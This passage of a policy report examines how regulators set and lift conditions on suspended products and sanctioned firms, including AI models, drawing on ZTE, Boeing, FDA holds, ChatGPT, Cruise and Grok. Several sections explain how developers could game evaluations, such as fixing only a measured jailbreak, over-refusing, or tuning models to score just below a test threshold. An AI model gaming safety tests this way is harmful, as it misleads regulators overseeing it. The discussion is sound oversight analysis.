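The department has also changed its export restrictions for reasons unrelated to any company's behaviour. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List to any business at least half owned by a listed company, which by one estimate could have raised the number of affected Chinese entities from about 1,300 to more than 20,000. China retaliated with controls on rare earth elements. According to CNAS, the two governments agreed in October to suspend both measures, and the department delayed its rule for a year.

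### ZTE's settlement

ZTE's case also became part of a trade negotiation, but the company had to accept demanding conditions. It pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping US technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees responsible, most of whom had received their full bonuses. The department then activated a suspended penalty, a seven-year denial order that cut ZTE off from US exports. ZTE's phones and network equipment depended on American chips, and within a month the company announced that its main operations had stopped.

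On 13 May President Trump wrote that he was working with Xi to get ZTE "back into business, fast". Under a settlement signed in June, ZTE paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again. It had to replace its entire board and senior leadership within 30 days and, for ten years, pay for a team of compliance coordinators chosen by the department and answerable to it. The department lifted the denial order on 13 July, 89 days after imposing it.

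Senators from both parties, including Marco Rubio and Chuck Schumer, objected that Trump had traded away a security and law-enforcement measure. In June the Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the penalties, but Congress dropped that provision from the final law and restricted government purchases of ZTE equipment instead. Trump had linked the case to trade talks, which makes it hard to accept the claim by Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, that it was an enforcement matter separate from trade.

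The conditions were better than how the government arrived at them. ZTE's managers had lied to the department, so it made sense to replace them and install outsiders who could check what the new managers reported. But the critics were right about the effect on other companies. A Chinese manufacturer watching the case would have learned that a call from Xi could get a seven-year order reopened in a few weeks.

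### The World Bank's conditional release

The World Bank debars firms for fraud, corruption and similar misconduct in projects it finances. Its usual sanction is debarment with conditional release. The Bank starts from a minimum term of three years and adjusts it for the seriousness of the offence and the firm's cooperation. The firm can return only once the minimum term has ended and it has met the conditions in its sanction.

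When the Bank sanctions a construction company for paying a bribe to win a road contract, its sanctions officer sets the term and conditions. If the company contests the case, the Bank's Sanctions Board sets them instead. The company can then work with the Bank's Integrity Compliance Officer, who compares the company's existing rules with the Bank's published guidelines. The company assesses where bribery is most likely, perhaps among the local agents who help it win contracts. It then writes rules for hiring agents, trains its staff, opens a channel for reporting misconduct, and disciplines people who break the rules.

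The company also has to put the programme into practice. The officer can ask which agents the company turned away and what happened after an employee reported a suspicious payment. At the end of the term the officer decides whether the company has met the conditions, and the debarment continues if it hasn't. The company can appeal to the Sanctions Board, but the board asks only whether the officer abused his or her discretion.

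The Canadian engineering group SNC-Lavalin shows how the incentive can work for a large firm. In 2013 the World Bank debarred one of its main subsidiaries for ten years over misconduct linked to a bridge project in Bangladesh, but agreed to shorten the term to eight if the company met the Bank's conditions. The Bank released it in April 2021. Other development banks generally honour World Bank debarments of more than a year, so the company had far more to gain from release than access to one lender.

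Counting only the firms that reach a release decision would overstate how well the World Bank's system works, because it leaves out firms that never try to comply. A small contractor, for example, might reasonably decide that a new compliance department would cost more than its World Bank contracts are worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Bank debars 100 firms, 40 work with the compliance officer, and 36 of those earn release. The success rate is 90 percent among firms that took part but 36 percent among all debarred firms.

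### Terms for a barred AI developer

Suppose a regulator bars an AI developer because its managers concealed several incidents in which customers used its models for cyberattacks. The developer would have to meet different conditions for readmission under each system.

| Model for the condition | What the developer would have to do | What the demand reaches |
|---|---|---|
| OFAC petition | Argue that the concealment has stopped; list its owners, executives and subsidiaries | Mostly paperwork, unless officials investigate further |
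| Entity List | Convince every department on a committee that it is no longer a risk | Whatever each department cares about |
| Unverified List | Let inspectors visit and confirm who is using its models | Conduct, but only at the time of the visit |
| ZTE settlement | Pay a penalty, replace its leadership, and fund a monitor who reports to the regulator | Conduct, for as long as the monitor stays |
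| World Bank release | Serve a minimum term, build an incident-reporting programme, and show that it works | Conduct, if the officer examines real cases |

The developer that hid the incidents may well have had a written incident policy and a certificate showing that every employee had completed a course. To judge its conduct rather than its paperwork, the regulator needs information that the developer's managers didn't select. A monitor could draw a random sample from the developer's complete records of serious incidents and check whether each one appeared in its reports to the regulator. If the developer was hiding 5 percent of them, a sample of 60 would include at least one hidden incident about 95 percent of the time. The calculation fails if managers can delete records before the monitor sees them, so the regulator would also have to control how the developer stores them.

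Replacing managers changes conduct only if the right people leave. The regulator should remove whoever ordered the concealment, and check that they don't return as consultants or keep control through their shares. ZTE had to replace its whole board, which was quick and easy to verify. At an AI developer, the same demand could also remove the executives who had argued for disclosing the incidents.

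The World Bank's conditions suit this case best, but a three-year minimum is too slow for the AI market. The regulator could instead follow the order of events in ZTE's settlement. Within about three months, the developer would hand over its records, remove the managers responsible and accept a monitor. It could then return to the market while the monitor spent several years checking whether the developer's reports were complete.

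## How have regulators returned suspended products to use?

A safety suspension should be easier to end than a sanction on a country, partly because the regulator can often test the repair. The manufacturer usually wants to make the repair, since it can't sell a grounded aircraft. A suspension can still last for years, particularly when the regulator has stopped trusting the company as well as the product.

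### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the model keep flying. It ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure in the interim and told Boeing to work on the flight-control software. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the model three days later.

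The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), set no end date and gave only a vague condition for lifting it. The agency's head would lift the order on deciding that it was "no longer necessary to address an emergency". The FAA could hardly have been more precise on 13 March, because it had only just found signs that the two crashes might share a cause.

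The explicit condition came out of the investigation. The agency's final summary, FAA (2020), lists seven safety issues, most involving software called MCAS. MCAS moves a control surface on the tail to push the nose down when the plane is flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. In each crash, a single faulty sensor activated it. Whenever the pilots corrected the plane's position and released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

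The FAA required these changes before flights resumed:

- MCAS compares two sensors and shuts down if their readings differ too much.
- It activates once for each steep-angle event instead of repeatedly.
- It stops pushing while the pilots can still control the nose with the control column alone.
- Pilots have eight new or revised emergency procedures and take extra training.
- A warning that the sensors disagree works on every plane. Before, it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.
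- A new monitor across the two flight computers detects faulty commands to the tail and stops them.
- Repair shops check sensors for miscalibration, and airlines test both sensors on each plane before it flies again.

The sixth change fixes a very unlikely computer failure that Boeing and the FAA found while reviewing the whole system. Boeing also had to move some wiring after finding that it broke the FAA's separation rules. The list grew while Boeing was working through it because these faults were already in the aircraft, not because Boeing was making good progress, so this was not an example of the ratchet effect. A regulator that tests a repair thoroughly will probably find other faults nearby.

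FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) gives the dates of the main stages.

| Stage | Date | Months after grounding |
|---|---|---|
| First round of failure tests ends | November 2019 | 8 |
| Airline crews test the pilots' workload | Early December 2019 | 9 |
| First software audit | Mid-June 2020 | 15 |
| Certification flight tests | Around 1 July 2020 | 16 |
| Final failure tests end | 13 August 2020 | 17 |
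| Final software audit ends | 14 September 2020 | 18 |
| Four regulators finish evaluating pilot training | 22 September 2020 | 18 |
| Boeing submits its final design documents | 16 October 2020 | 19 |
| FAA approves the design | 17 November 2020 | 20 |
| FAA lifts the grounding | 18 November 2020 | 20 |

The FAA approved the design 32 days after Boeing submitted the final documents. A strict deadline for that decision would have saved little time, because redesign and testing took the other 19 months.

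The FAA was responsible for much of that testing, and its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. The FAA normally delegates some findings to a manufacturer's employees, but this time it delegated none to Boeing. It also asked experts who had not worked on the original certification to examine the repairs. The agency had approved the faulty design, so it had to restore confidence in its own judgement as well as Boeing's.

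The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) ended the US grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX but required airlines to make repairs to each existing plane in the US before it flew again. FAA staff inspected each newly built plane. Other countries made their own decisions about lifting their groundings.

Some MAX planes were grounded again in 2024 because of a different fault. On 5 January a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. The FAA grounded about 171 planes the next day and asked for data from 40 inspections. On 24 January it approved a list of checks on bolts, fittings and guide tracks, and each plane could return to service once it passed them (FAA, 2024). The FAA could set this condition within 18 days of the grounding because the plug's original design was safe, so inspectors only had to confirm that each plane matched it.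 In 2019 the design itself was at fault, so Boeing had to produce a new one before inspectors could check planes against it.

The FAA dealt with Boeing's conduct separately in 2024, refusing to let the company expand MAX production until the agency was satisfied that Boeing had fixed its quality-control problems. Airlines could therefore fly the repaired planes while the FAA was still investigating the factories.

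### Wells Fargo's growth cap

The US Federal Reserve placed a similar restriction on Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks, in 2018. The Fed let the bank keep operating after widespread abuses of its customers, but capped its total assets.

Wells Fargo had to improve its governance and risk management and complete a third-party review of the improvements before the Federal Reserve would remove its cap on the bank's growth (Federal Reserve, 2025). ICBA, a trade association of community banks, reports that the Fed also required the bank to replace three board members (*Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo*, 2025). Wells Fargo (2025) describes "wide-ranging requirements" covering the effectiveness of its board and its company-wide programmes for compliance and operational risk, which is the risk of losses from failed procedures or misconduct.

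The Fed lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) reports that officials examined the bank's repairs and the third-party assessments, and also assessed its governance and risk management themselves. The Fed's own assessment was a useful safeguard because a reviewer that a bank hires has some reason to please it.

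The reasons this took seven years are harder to establish. The conditions explain part of it. A bank can replace three directors in a few months, but a risk programme has to work in every branch and business line, and examiners need to watch it operate before they can judge it. The bank also changed chief executives. Tim Sloan resigned in March 2019, and Charlie Scharf, who eventually got the cap removed, did not start until that October, about 20 months after the Fed imposed it.

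Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) quotes Michael Barr, a Fed governor, crediting "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision". Barr ran supervision at the Fed until February 2025, so he had an interest in praising it. His explanation is plausible but leaves out which requirements the bank failed to meet in, say, 2021. Without that history, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from the bank's slow progress and how much from the regulator's caution.

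The Fed was explicit about the subjects the bank had to work on, but much less explicit about the standard it had to meet. A board told to "improve governance" can't tell from that instruction when it has finished.

### Holds on drug trials

US drug regulators give a company a more specific list and work to a deadline themselves. A clinical hold is an order from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that delays a proposed drug trial or suspends an ongoing one. During a hold, the company may not give the drug to new participants, and existing participants normally stop taking it.

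FDA's *IND Application Procedures* describes how the agency imposes and lifts a clinical hold on a drug trial. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, officials first try to resolve the problem with the company. They can impose the hold by telephone but must explain the reasons in writing within 30 days. The company then sends a "complete response" that answers every deficiency in the letter. The FDA has 30 calendar days to decide whether the response is satisfactory.

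In one of the FDA's examples of a deficiency, animal studies do not support the dose planned for people. Because the company knows the objection, it can run another study or propose a lower dose, whichever is cheaper.

Congress required the 30-day reply by statute, and FDA (1998) wrote the requirement into the agency's regulations. If the FDA misses the deadline, the company still may not resume the trial until the agency says so. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency answered 263 of 288 responses on time in the 2024 fiscal year, or 91 percent. The preliminary figure for 2025 is 89 percent, just under the FDA's 90 percent goal. Publishing the figures gives officials some reason to answer on time.

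These numbers are counts of replies, some of which may be refusals. Other data show how holds end. The FDA's main drug centre received 1,410 initial applications to test new drugs in fiscal year 2013 and put 125 on hold within 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year. Priti Hegde and co-authors identified 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021. The 29 that concerned toxicity took a median of 74 days to resolve.

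Clinical holds on cell and gene therapies last longer. Companies announced 33 of them between 2020 and 2022. By the end of the study, the FDA had lifted about 80 percent, after an average of 6.2 months. The most common remedy was to change the trial's design. Companies don't announce every hold, so the public samples may miss small trials that sponsors quietly abandoned.

The FDA's 30-day deadline limits how long a company waits for an answer, but the company still has to do the work. A typical toxicity case took 74 days, so if the FDA used all 30 days for a single reply, about six weeks was spent on everything else.

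The FDA puts some drugs on hold more than once. Clinical Leader (2024) gives the example of Lyfgenia, a gene therapy for sickle cell disease. The first hold, in 2021, followed a participant's diagnosis with a serious bone-marrow disorder. The second covered only patients under 18, after one of them developed persistent anaemia. Doctors traced the anaemia to an underlying genetic condition, and the FDA lifted the hold once later trials had procedures to screen for it. The FDA eventually approved Lyfgenia. A second hold is therefore weak evidence that the FDA was wrong to lift the first.

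### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, handled ChatGPT much as the FDA handles a trial. On 31 March 2023 it temporarily barred OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, from processing Italian users' data. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that the authority acted after hearing of a breach affecting users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. The Garante also objected that OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data and had no way to check users' ages.

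On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting its ban, and the next day it announced them in its *ChatGPT* (2023), with a deadline of 30 April. OpenAI had to explain its data processing, let people exercise their rights over their data, and settle its legal basis for training on that data. It also had to plan how to keep out children under 13, and older minors without their parents' consent, and run a publicity campaign by 15 May. Computer Weekly quotes the Garante as saying that if OpenAI met the conditions, the urgency behind the ban would be over, and that it would lift the ban "only in that case".

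ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the ban and 17 days after the regulator issued its list of conditions. OpenAI had a public list and a date to work towards, but Anthropic's customers had neither during the Fable 5 suspension.

Anyone in Italy could check some of the Garante's conditions for restoring ChatGPT by opening the website and looking for the new notices and the age question. They could not check the legal basis for training this way, and IAPP's *ChatGPT resolves Garante's data protection concerns* reported that it was unclear how OpenAI had dealt with the claims about data processing. The publicity campaign wasn't due until after the service came back, so the Garante had to trust OpenAI to run it.

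The authority handled this uncertainty by lifting the ban when it thought the urgency had passed, while continuing to investigate whether OpenAI had broken the law. A regulator that expects a long investigation can use this approach to avoid keeping a product off the market until the investigation ends.

The case is a less useful guide to faults that are harder to fix. OpenAI mostly had to write notices, build forms and add an age check, none of which required retraining its model. If engineers don't yet know how to fix a fault, giving the developer a list of requirements and a deadline won't get it fixed in 17 days.

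### Cruise in California

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, also received a list but never got its permits back. On 2 October 2023, one of its driverless cars was involved in a collision in San Francisco that seriously injured a pedestrian. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's permits to deploy its cars and to test them without a driver.

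The California DMV cited safety when it suspended Cruise's permits. It also objected that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of a collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. The department said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* that it had given Cruise the steps for applying to get the permits back. It set no time limit on the suspension and would not approve an application until the company had met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction".

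Cruise therefore knew more than the public did about what it had to do to end the suspension, but the department would still make the final decision. In November 2023, within weeks of the suspension, Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change how the software behaves after a collision. The recall could not show that managers would tell the regulator everything after the next crash.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money required and growing competition. The suspension probably contributed, since a rival could carry paying passengers in San Francisco while Cruise could not. But General Motors might have made the same decision without it, because robotaxis were expensive and Cruise was losing heavily. When a suspension has no end date, a company in a fast-moving market can abandon the product before the regulator decides whether to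 allow it back.

### Grok in Southeast Asia

Indonesia lifted its block more quickly. In January 2026 it had become the first country to block Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people could use it to make sexualised images. Within days, Ang (2026) reported in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* that Malaysia was also acting, and the Philippines followed.

The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that Indonesia let Grok return after three weeks "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision". Malaysia and the Philippines had already lifted their bans on 23 January, according to *Indonesia lifts Grok ban conditionally*, a report on The Biggish, a small news site.

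X Corp, the Musk company that runs the social network where many people use Grok, made its promises in a letter to the Indonesian minister. Marketech APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* lists stronger technical protections, limits on certain features, better enforcement of internal policies, and procedures for responding to incidents. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* also reports that Alexander Sabar, a ministry official, called the arrangement "measurable" and said the ministry could evaluate it at any time. The ministry could block Grok again if it found violations.

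It is unclear whether X kept its promises. The reported commitments set no measurable standard, such as the share of prohibited requests that Grok must refuse. If a user produced one sexualised image in March, X and the ministry could disagree over whether X had broken its commitments or the image only showed that no filter is perfect.

Indonesia could have set a better condition with little effort. Officials could have sent Grok several hundred requests to sexualise photographs of consenting volunteers, before and after the repair, and published how many it refused each time. Like all tests of AI models, this one would have had limits, but it would have given the ministry a baseline for its supervision.

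### Comparing the cases

| Case | Stated criterion | Who tested the repair | Duration | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | Vague at first; later, fixes for seven safety issues | FAA, with outside experts and foreign regulators | 20 months | A different fault grounded some planes in 2024 |
| Wells Fargo, 2018–2025 | Better governance and risk management, and an outside review | Outside reviewers, then the Fed | More than 7 years | Too early to judge |
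| US clinical holds | Written list of deficiencies | FDA, mostly from the company's data | Median of 74 days for toxicity holds on cancer drugs | Sometimes; Lyfgenia had two holds for different problems |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Published list with a deadline | Garante | 4 weeks | The investigation continued after the return |
| Cruise, from 2023 | Steps given to the company, to the DMV's satisfaction | California DMV | Never ended | Cruise did not return |
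| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Written promises from X | No published test | 3 weeks | Unclear |

These six cases cannot establish what causes a suspension to end quickly or well, because they were chosen from well-known ones and their products, faults and regulators differ in too many ways at once. ChatGPT had a published list of conditions and came back within a month, but its faults were also easy to fix and its owner was eager to bring it back, so nobody can tell from this table how long the ban would have lasted without the list.

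A few cases can still disprove a general rule. Wells Fargo's regulator stated its conditions, and the restriction still lasted seven years. Grok returned quickly on loose promises, so a short suspension doesn't prove that the exit condition was good. Regulators around the world accepted the MAX as safe enough to return, even though its grounding order began with a vague condition. That worked because the FAA turned the condition into a list once it understood the fault, and because Boeing could afford to wait.

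The length of a suspension seems to depend more on the repair than on the wording of the order. Adding an age check takes days, redesigning flight software takes many months, and changing how a large bank manages risk takes years. A regulator can shorten the time its own decisions take, as the FDA does, but for the 737 MAX that time was about one month of a twenty-month grounding.

Clinical holds offer the best chance of a more rigorous answer, because the FDA handles hundreds of responses a year under one set of rules. Researchers with access to its letters could compare holds for similar faults to see whether companies repaired the fault sooner when officials had described it precisely, and whether the FDA was then less likely to have to stop the same trials again.

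## How specific should the conditions be?

The FDA has to tell a company in writing what is wrong with its drug trial, whereas Cruise had to meet its conditions "to the department's satisfaction". Regulators have some good reasons for leaving a condition vague, although the FDA's approach looks better for everyone.

An explicit condition lets a developer start the right repair immediately instead of spending weeks finding out what officials want. It also makes favouritism harder. If an agency publishes a criterion, then lifts restrictions on a developer that hasn't met it but keeps them on one that has, the second developer has evidence to take to a court or a newspaper. Explicit criteria don't guarantee equal treatment, as US officials showed by treating allies leniently under the human trafficking sanctions, but they make leniency much easier for outsiders to recognise.

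A vague condition lets the regulator respond to facts it did not know when it wrote the order, such as the extra faults that the FAA and Boeing found in the 737 MAX. It also gives the developer no fixed target to game and reveals less to attackers about what the government fears. Preserving the regulator's bargaining power is the weakest reason for vagueness, since the regulator can use that power to get things unrelated to the hazard.

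### Rules and standards

Legal scholars describe this as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while "drive carefully" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, both for the people deciding how to behave and for whoever judges them later.

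Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator's experts need 30 weeks to write a precise exit condition for jailbreaks and two weeks to apply it to each suspended model. A vague condition takes two weeks to write but six to apply to each model. The precise condition then saves the regulator work only if the regulator suspends more than seven models. Governments have suspended very few so far, so a vague condition seems likely to mean less work for the regulator. Kaplow also counts the work of those who must interpret the law. If ten developers would each spend three extra weeks working out what the vague condition means, the precise one takes less work in total even if the regulator never suspends a model.

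Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a legal command is from when the detail is supplied. Exit conditions can fail in either respect. Lutnick's letter of 30 June named three commitments, but he sent it on the day he lifted the suspension, too late to guide any repairs. The FAA's grounding order was vague at first, but the agency filled in the details while Boeing was still redesigning the aircraft. A regulator can therefore leave a condition vague at first without doing much harm, provided it supplies the details before the developer has to commit most of its money.

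### How a developer responds to an uncertain requirement

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that uncertainty about a legal requirement has two opposing effects on a profit-maximising firm. The firm may escape punishment even if it does too little, which weakens its incentive to comply. But extra care also improves its chance of being found compliant, which can lead it to do more than the law requires.

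A small model shows both effects. A developer gains 100 if its repaired model passes, and each unit of effort costs it 10. It must choose its effort, *x*, before it learns the level the regulator requires. It believes that this level follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of *σ*, so a larger *σ* means a vaguer condition. Its expected profit is

100 × Φ((*x* − 5)/*σ*) − 10*x*,

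where Φ gives the probability that the required level is no higher than *x*. In the earlier model of the developer's decision, the chance *p* that a repair would end the restriction was a fixed number. Here it rises with effort. The developer keeps adding effort as long as another unit would raise its chance of passing by more than ten percentage points.

| Standard deviation | Effort chosen | Chance of passing | Expected profit |
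|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no uncertainty) | 5.0 | 100% | 50 |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 99% | 44 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 95% | 29 |
| 2.4 | 7.4 | 84% | 10 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 8% | 8 |

With a little uncertainty, the developer adds a safety margin, which grows until the standard deviation reaches about 2.4. At about 3, the developer gives up on repairs. With a standard deviation of 3.5, its best attempt at repair would take 6.8 units of effort and pass 70 percent of the time, for an expected profit of less than 2. It can expect more profit from repairing nothing and relying on the 8 percent chance that the regulator will accept the model as it is.

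The average requirement is 5 in every row, and the regulator is as likely to ask for more than 5 as for less. But errors that are equally likely in both directions do not cancel out in their effect on behaviour, a point Calfee and Craswell make about the law in general.

The developer works harder in the middle rows than it would under a clear requirement of 5, but an official could get the same effort without vagueness by openly requiring 6.7. The developer would then pass for certain and expect a profit of 33 instead of 29, and the public would get the same repair. A developer facing a standard deviation of 1 should prefer any clear requirement up to about 7.1. This fits Baker and Raskolnikov's observation, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, that large corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear.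 According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), uncertainty harms firms when a bigger departure from the law makes enforcement more likely. Exit decisions probably work this way, because an official is more likely to refuse a model that falls far short.

Vagueness also limits how strict a regulator can be. The developer will meet any clear requirement below 10, where the repair costs as much as passing is worth. If the requirement is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1, the developer gives up once the average requirement exceeds about 7.9. A strict regulator therefore has more reason than a lenient one to state exactly what it wants.

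The excess caution comes from the all-or-nothing reward. A developer that narrowly misses the standard loses the full 100, so it has reason to do extra work to avoid a narrow miss. Calfee and Craswell compare this kind of penalty with one that charges a firm only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, so that a firm pays almost nothing for a narrow miss. Under that penalty, uncertainty about the standard leads only to too little effort. They suggest correcting either problem by adjusting the penalty for a narrow miss or by moving the standard. A regulator of AI models could adjust the penalty by giving limited access to a model that almost passes, though it would have to know the developer's costs quite well to choose the right amount of access.

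The model also limits the developer to one application. If the developer could instead raise its effort a little at a time, apply after each step, and get a free and immediate answer, its expected profit would rise to about 49 even with a standard deviation of 3.5. That is almost what it would earn under a clear requirement of 5. In practice, answers take time and money, and this approach fails if the regulator raises its demands whenever it sees progress. But a regulator that can't yet write a precise criterion can recover much of the benefit of having one by answering quickly and letting the developer try again.

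### Effort moves to what officials measure

So far we have treated effort as a single quantity. In practice, a developer has to divide effort among many tasks, and an explicit condition usually measures only some of them.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem in employment. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure. The paper also mentions a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

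In one economic model of incentives, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, so a stronger reward for one draws attention away from the rest. The harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. The best contract can even be a fixed wage that doesn't depend on measured performance.

A developer with 20 safety engineers might have a model suspended under an exit condition that counts only how often one known jailbreak succeeds. Searching for unknown jailbreaks would not help meet that condition, and might reveal a problem that delays the model's return. A manager who wants the model back would therefore assign all 20 engineers to the known jailbreak. The model could then return with that fault fixed, while the company knows less than it should about other faults.

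The condition can also lead a developer to make a worse fix. A safety classifier could block every attack by refusing every request. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one. A condition that measured only blocked attacks would have given the company no reason to avoid those errors, even though they would have bothered its customers.

The fixed wage doesn't transfer well to this setting, because the reward is returning to the market, and a regulator that allowed this regardless of the repair would remove the developer's reason to make it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's results on dividing up work are more useful. They show that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that strong rewards for the first kind don't draw effort away from the second. A regulator could likewise leave the repair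 to the developer and pay an outside laboratory to look for new jailbreaks. It could also forbid the developer to move staff off its own search for jailbreaks during the suspension, since the same paper treats restrictions on competing activities as a substitute for rewards.

Developers can game vague conditions too. A developer that must "satisfy" an official will put its effort into whatever it thinks the official notices, perhaps polished demonstrations and long reports. It is harder to train a model to pass an unpublished test than a published one, but it isn't obvious that guessing what impresses an official produces safer models.

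### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The US government has made some of its criteria secret. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

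The order also called for a voluntary framework, due within 60 days. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners. The order does not require the framework to be classified.

Although a voluntary review before release is not a restriction, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the framework, and that developers may not know in advance whether their models cross the threshold. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the June suspension of Anthropic's models affects companies' willingness to comply. A developer that has seen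 Commerce suspend a rival's best products may not see the review as fully voluntary, and would want to know what level of capability worries the government.

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it, or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

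By then the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October the government refused to release the key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the withheld records, which total 60 pages. They include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have a covered model before release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

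The government's letter stated that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and part of that argument is strong. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become much less informative. A foreign intelligence service could infer from the tests which attacks the agency considers feasible and which defences it thinks are weak. Even if only the threshold were published, a developer that wanted to avoid review might be able to tune a model to score just below it. A list of companies with early access to the most capable models would also help anyone planning to steal those models.

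None of this explains why the procedure has to be secret. The published order already names the official who decides and gives the length of the government's access, with no obvious harm. The White House could also publish how long the NSA takes to classify a model, whether a developer may contest the result, and what happens if officials find something alarming on day 29, while keeping the tests themselves secret. According to the letter, no part of the 60 pages can safely be released separately. That is hard to believe of all seven pages of the framework, although outsiders can't check. The government also relied on legal protections for internal advice and presidential communications, which have less to do with attackers.

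Secrecy also favours developers that already know the officials. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large companies have read the rules while developers of open-source models mostly have not. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering only models whose makers keep the code private. If that is right, open-source developers have less urgent need to see the rules. A small company building a closed model has a stronger complaint, because it may learn where the threshold is only after it has spent its money. Protect Democracy also argues that the administration has played companies off against one another and retaliated against AI developers. Whether or not that is fair, a secret threshold would let an official treat two developers differently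 with little risk of discovery.

The government could reduce this disadvantage by showing the threshold to any developer whose staff pass a security check, and by paying for small developers' checks. Legislators with security clearance could also compare how officials treated different companies. The public would still have to trust those legislators, but that is better than trusting the officials who made the decisions.

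### Outcomes, procedures and deadlines

A regulator doesn't have to make every part of an exit condition equally precise. The condition can be precise about the outcome ("fewer than one attack in a hundred succeeds"), the procedure ("an outside laboratory will test the version meant for release") or the deadline ("the agency will answer within 15 working days").

Outcomes are the hardest conditions to specify while the science is unsettled. Nobody can say with confidence how many successful attacks in a thousand make a model too dangerous to sell, because the answer depends on who the attackers are and what other tools they have. A regulator that sets a limit in the first week may choose one that is far too lax or that no developer can meet. If Anthropic is right that no model can fully resist jailbreaks, an agency that requires zero successful attacks would in effect impose a permanent ban.

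A comparison with other models is sometimes easier to defend than an absolute number. The regulator could require that the repaired model give attackers no more help than models already on the market. This would answer the complaint that a suspension singles out one developer for a capability its rivals also have. But if the rivals' models are dangerous too, the regulator would be accepting that level of danger, and each careless release would raise the level it accepts.

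Procedures and deadlines mostly concern the regulator's own conduct, so the regulator can commit to them on the first day, even before it knows what is wrong with the model. But they can be empty formalities, as the yearly reviews of US supply-chain exclusions may be. A tight deadline may also lead to hasty refusals, because an official who has ten days to decide on an ambiguous test result will probably say no.

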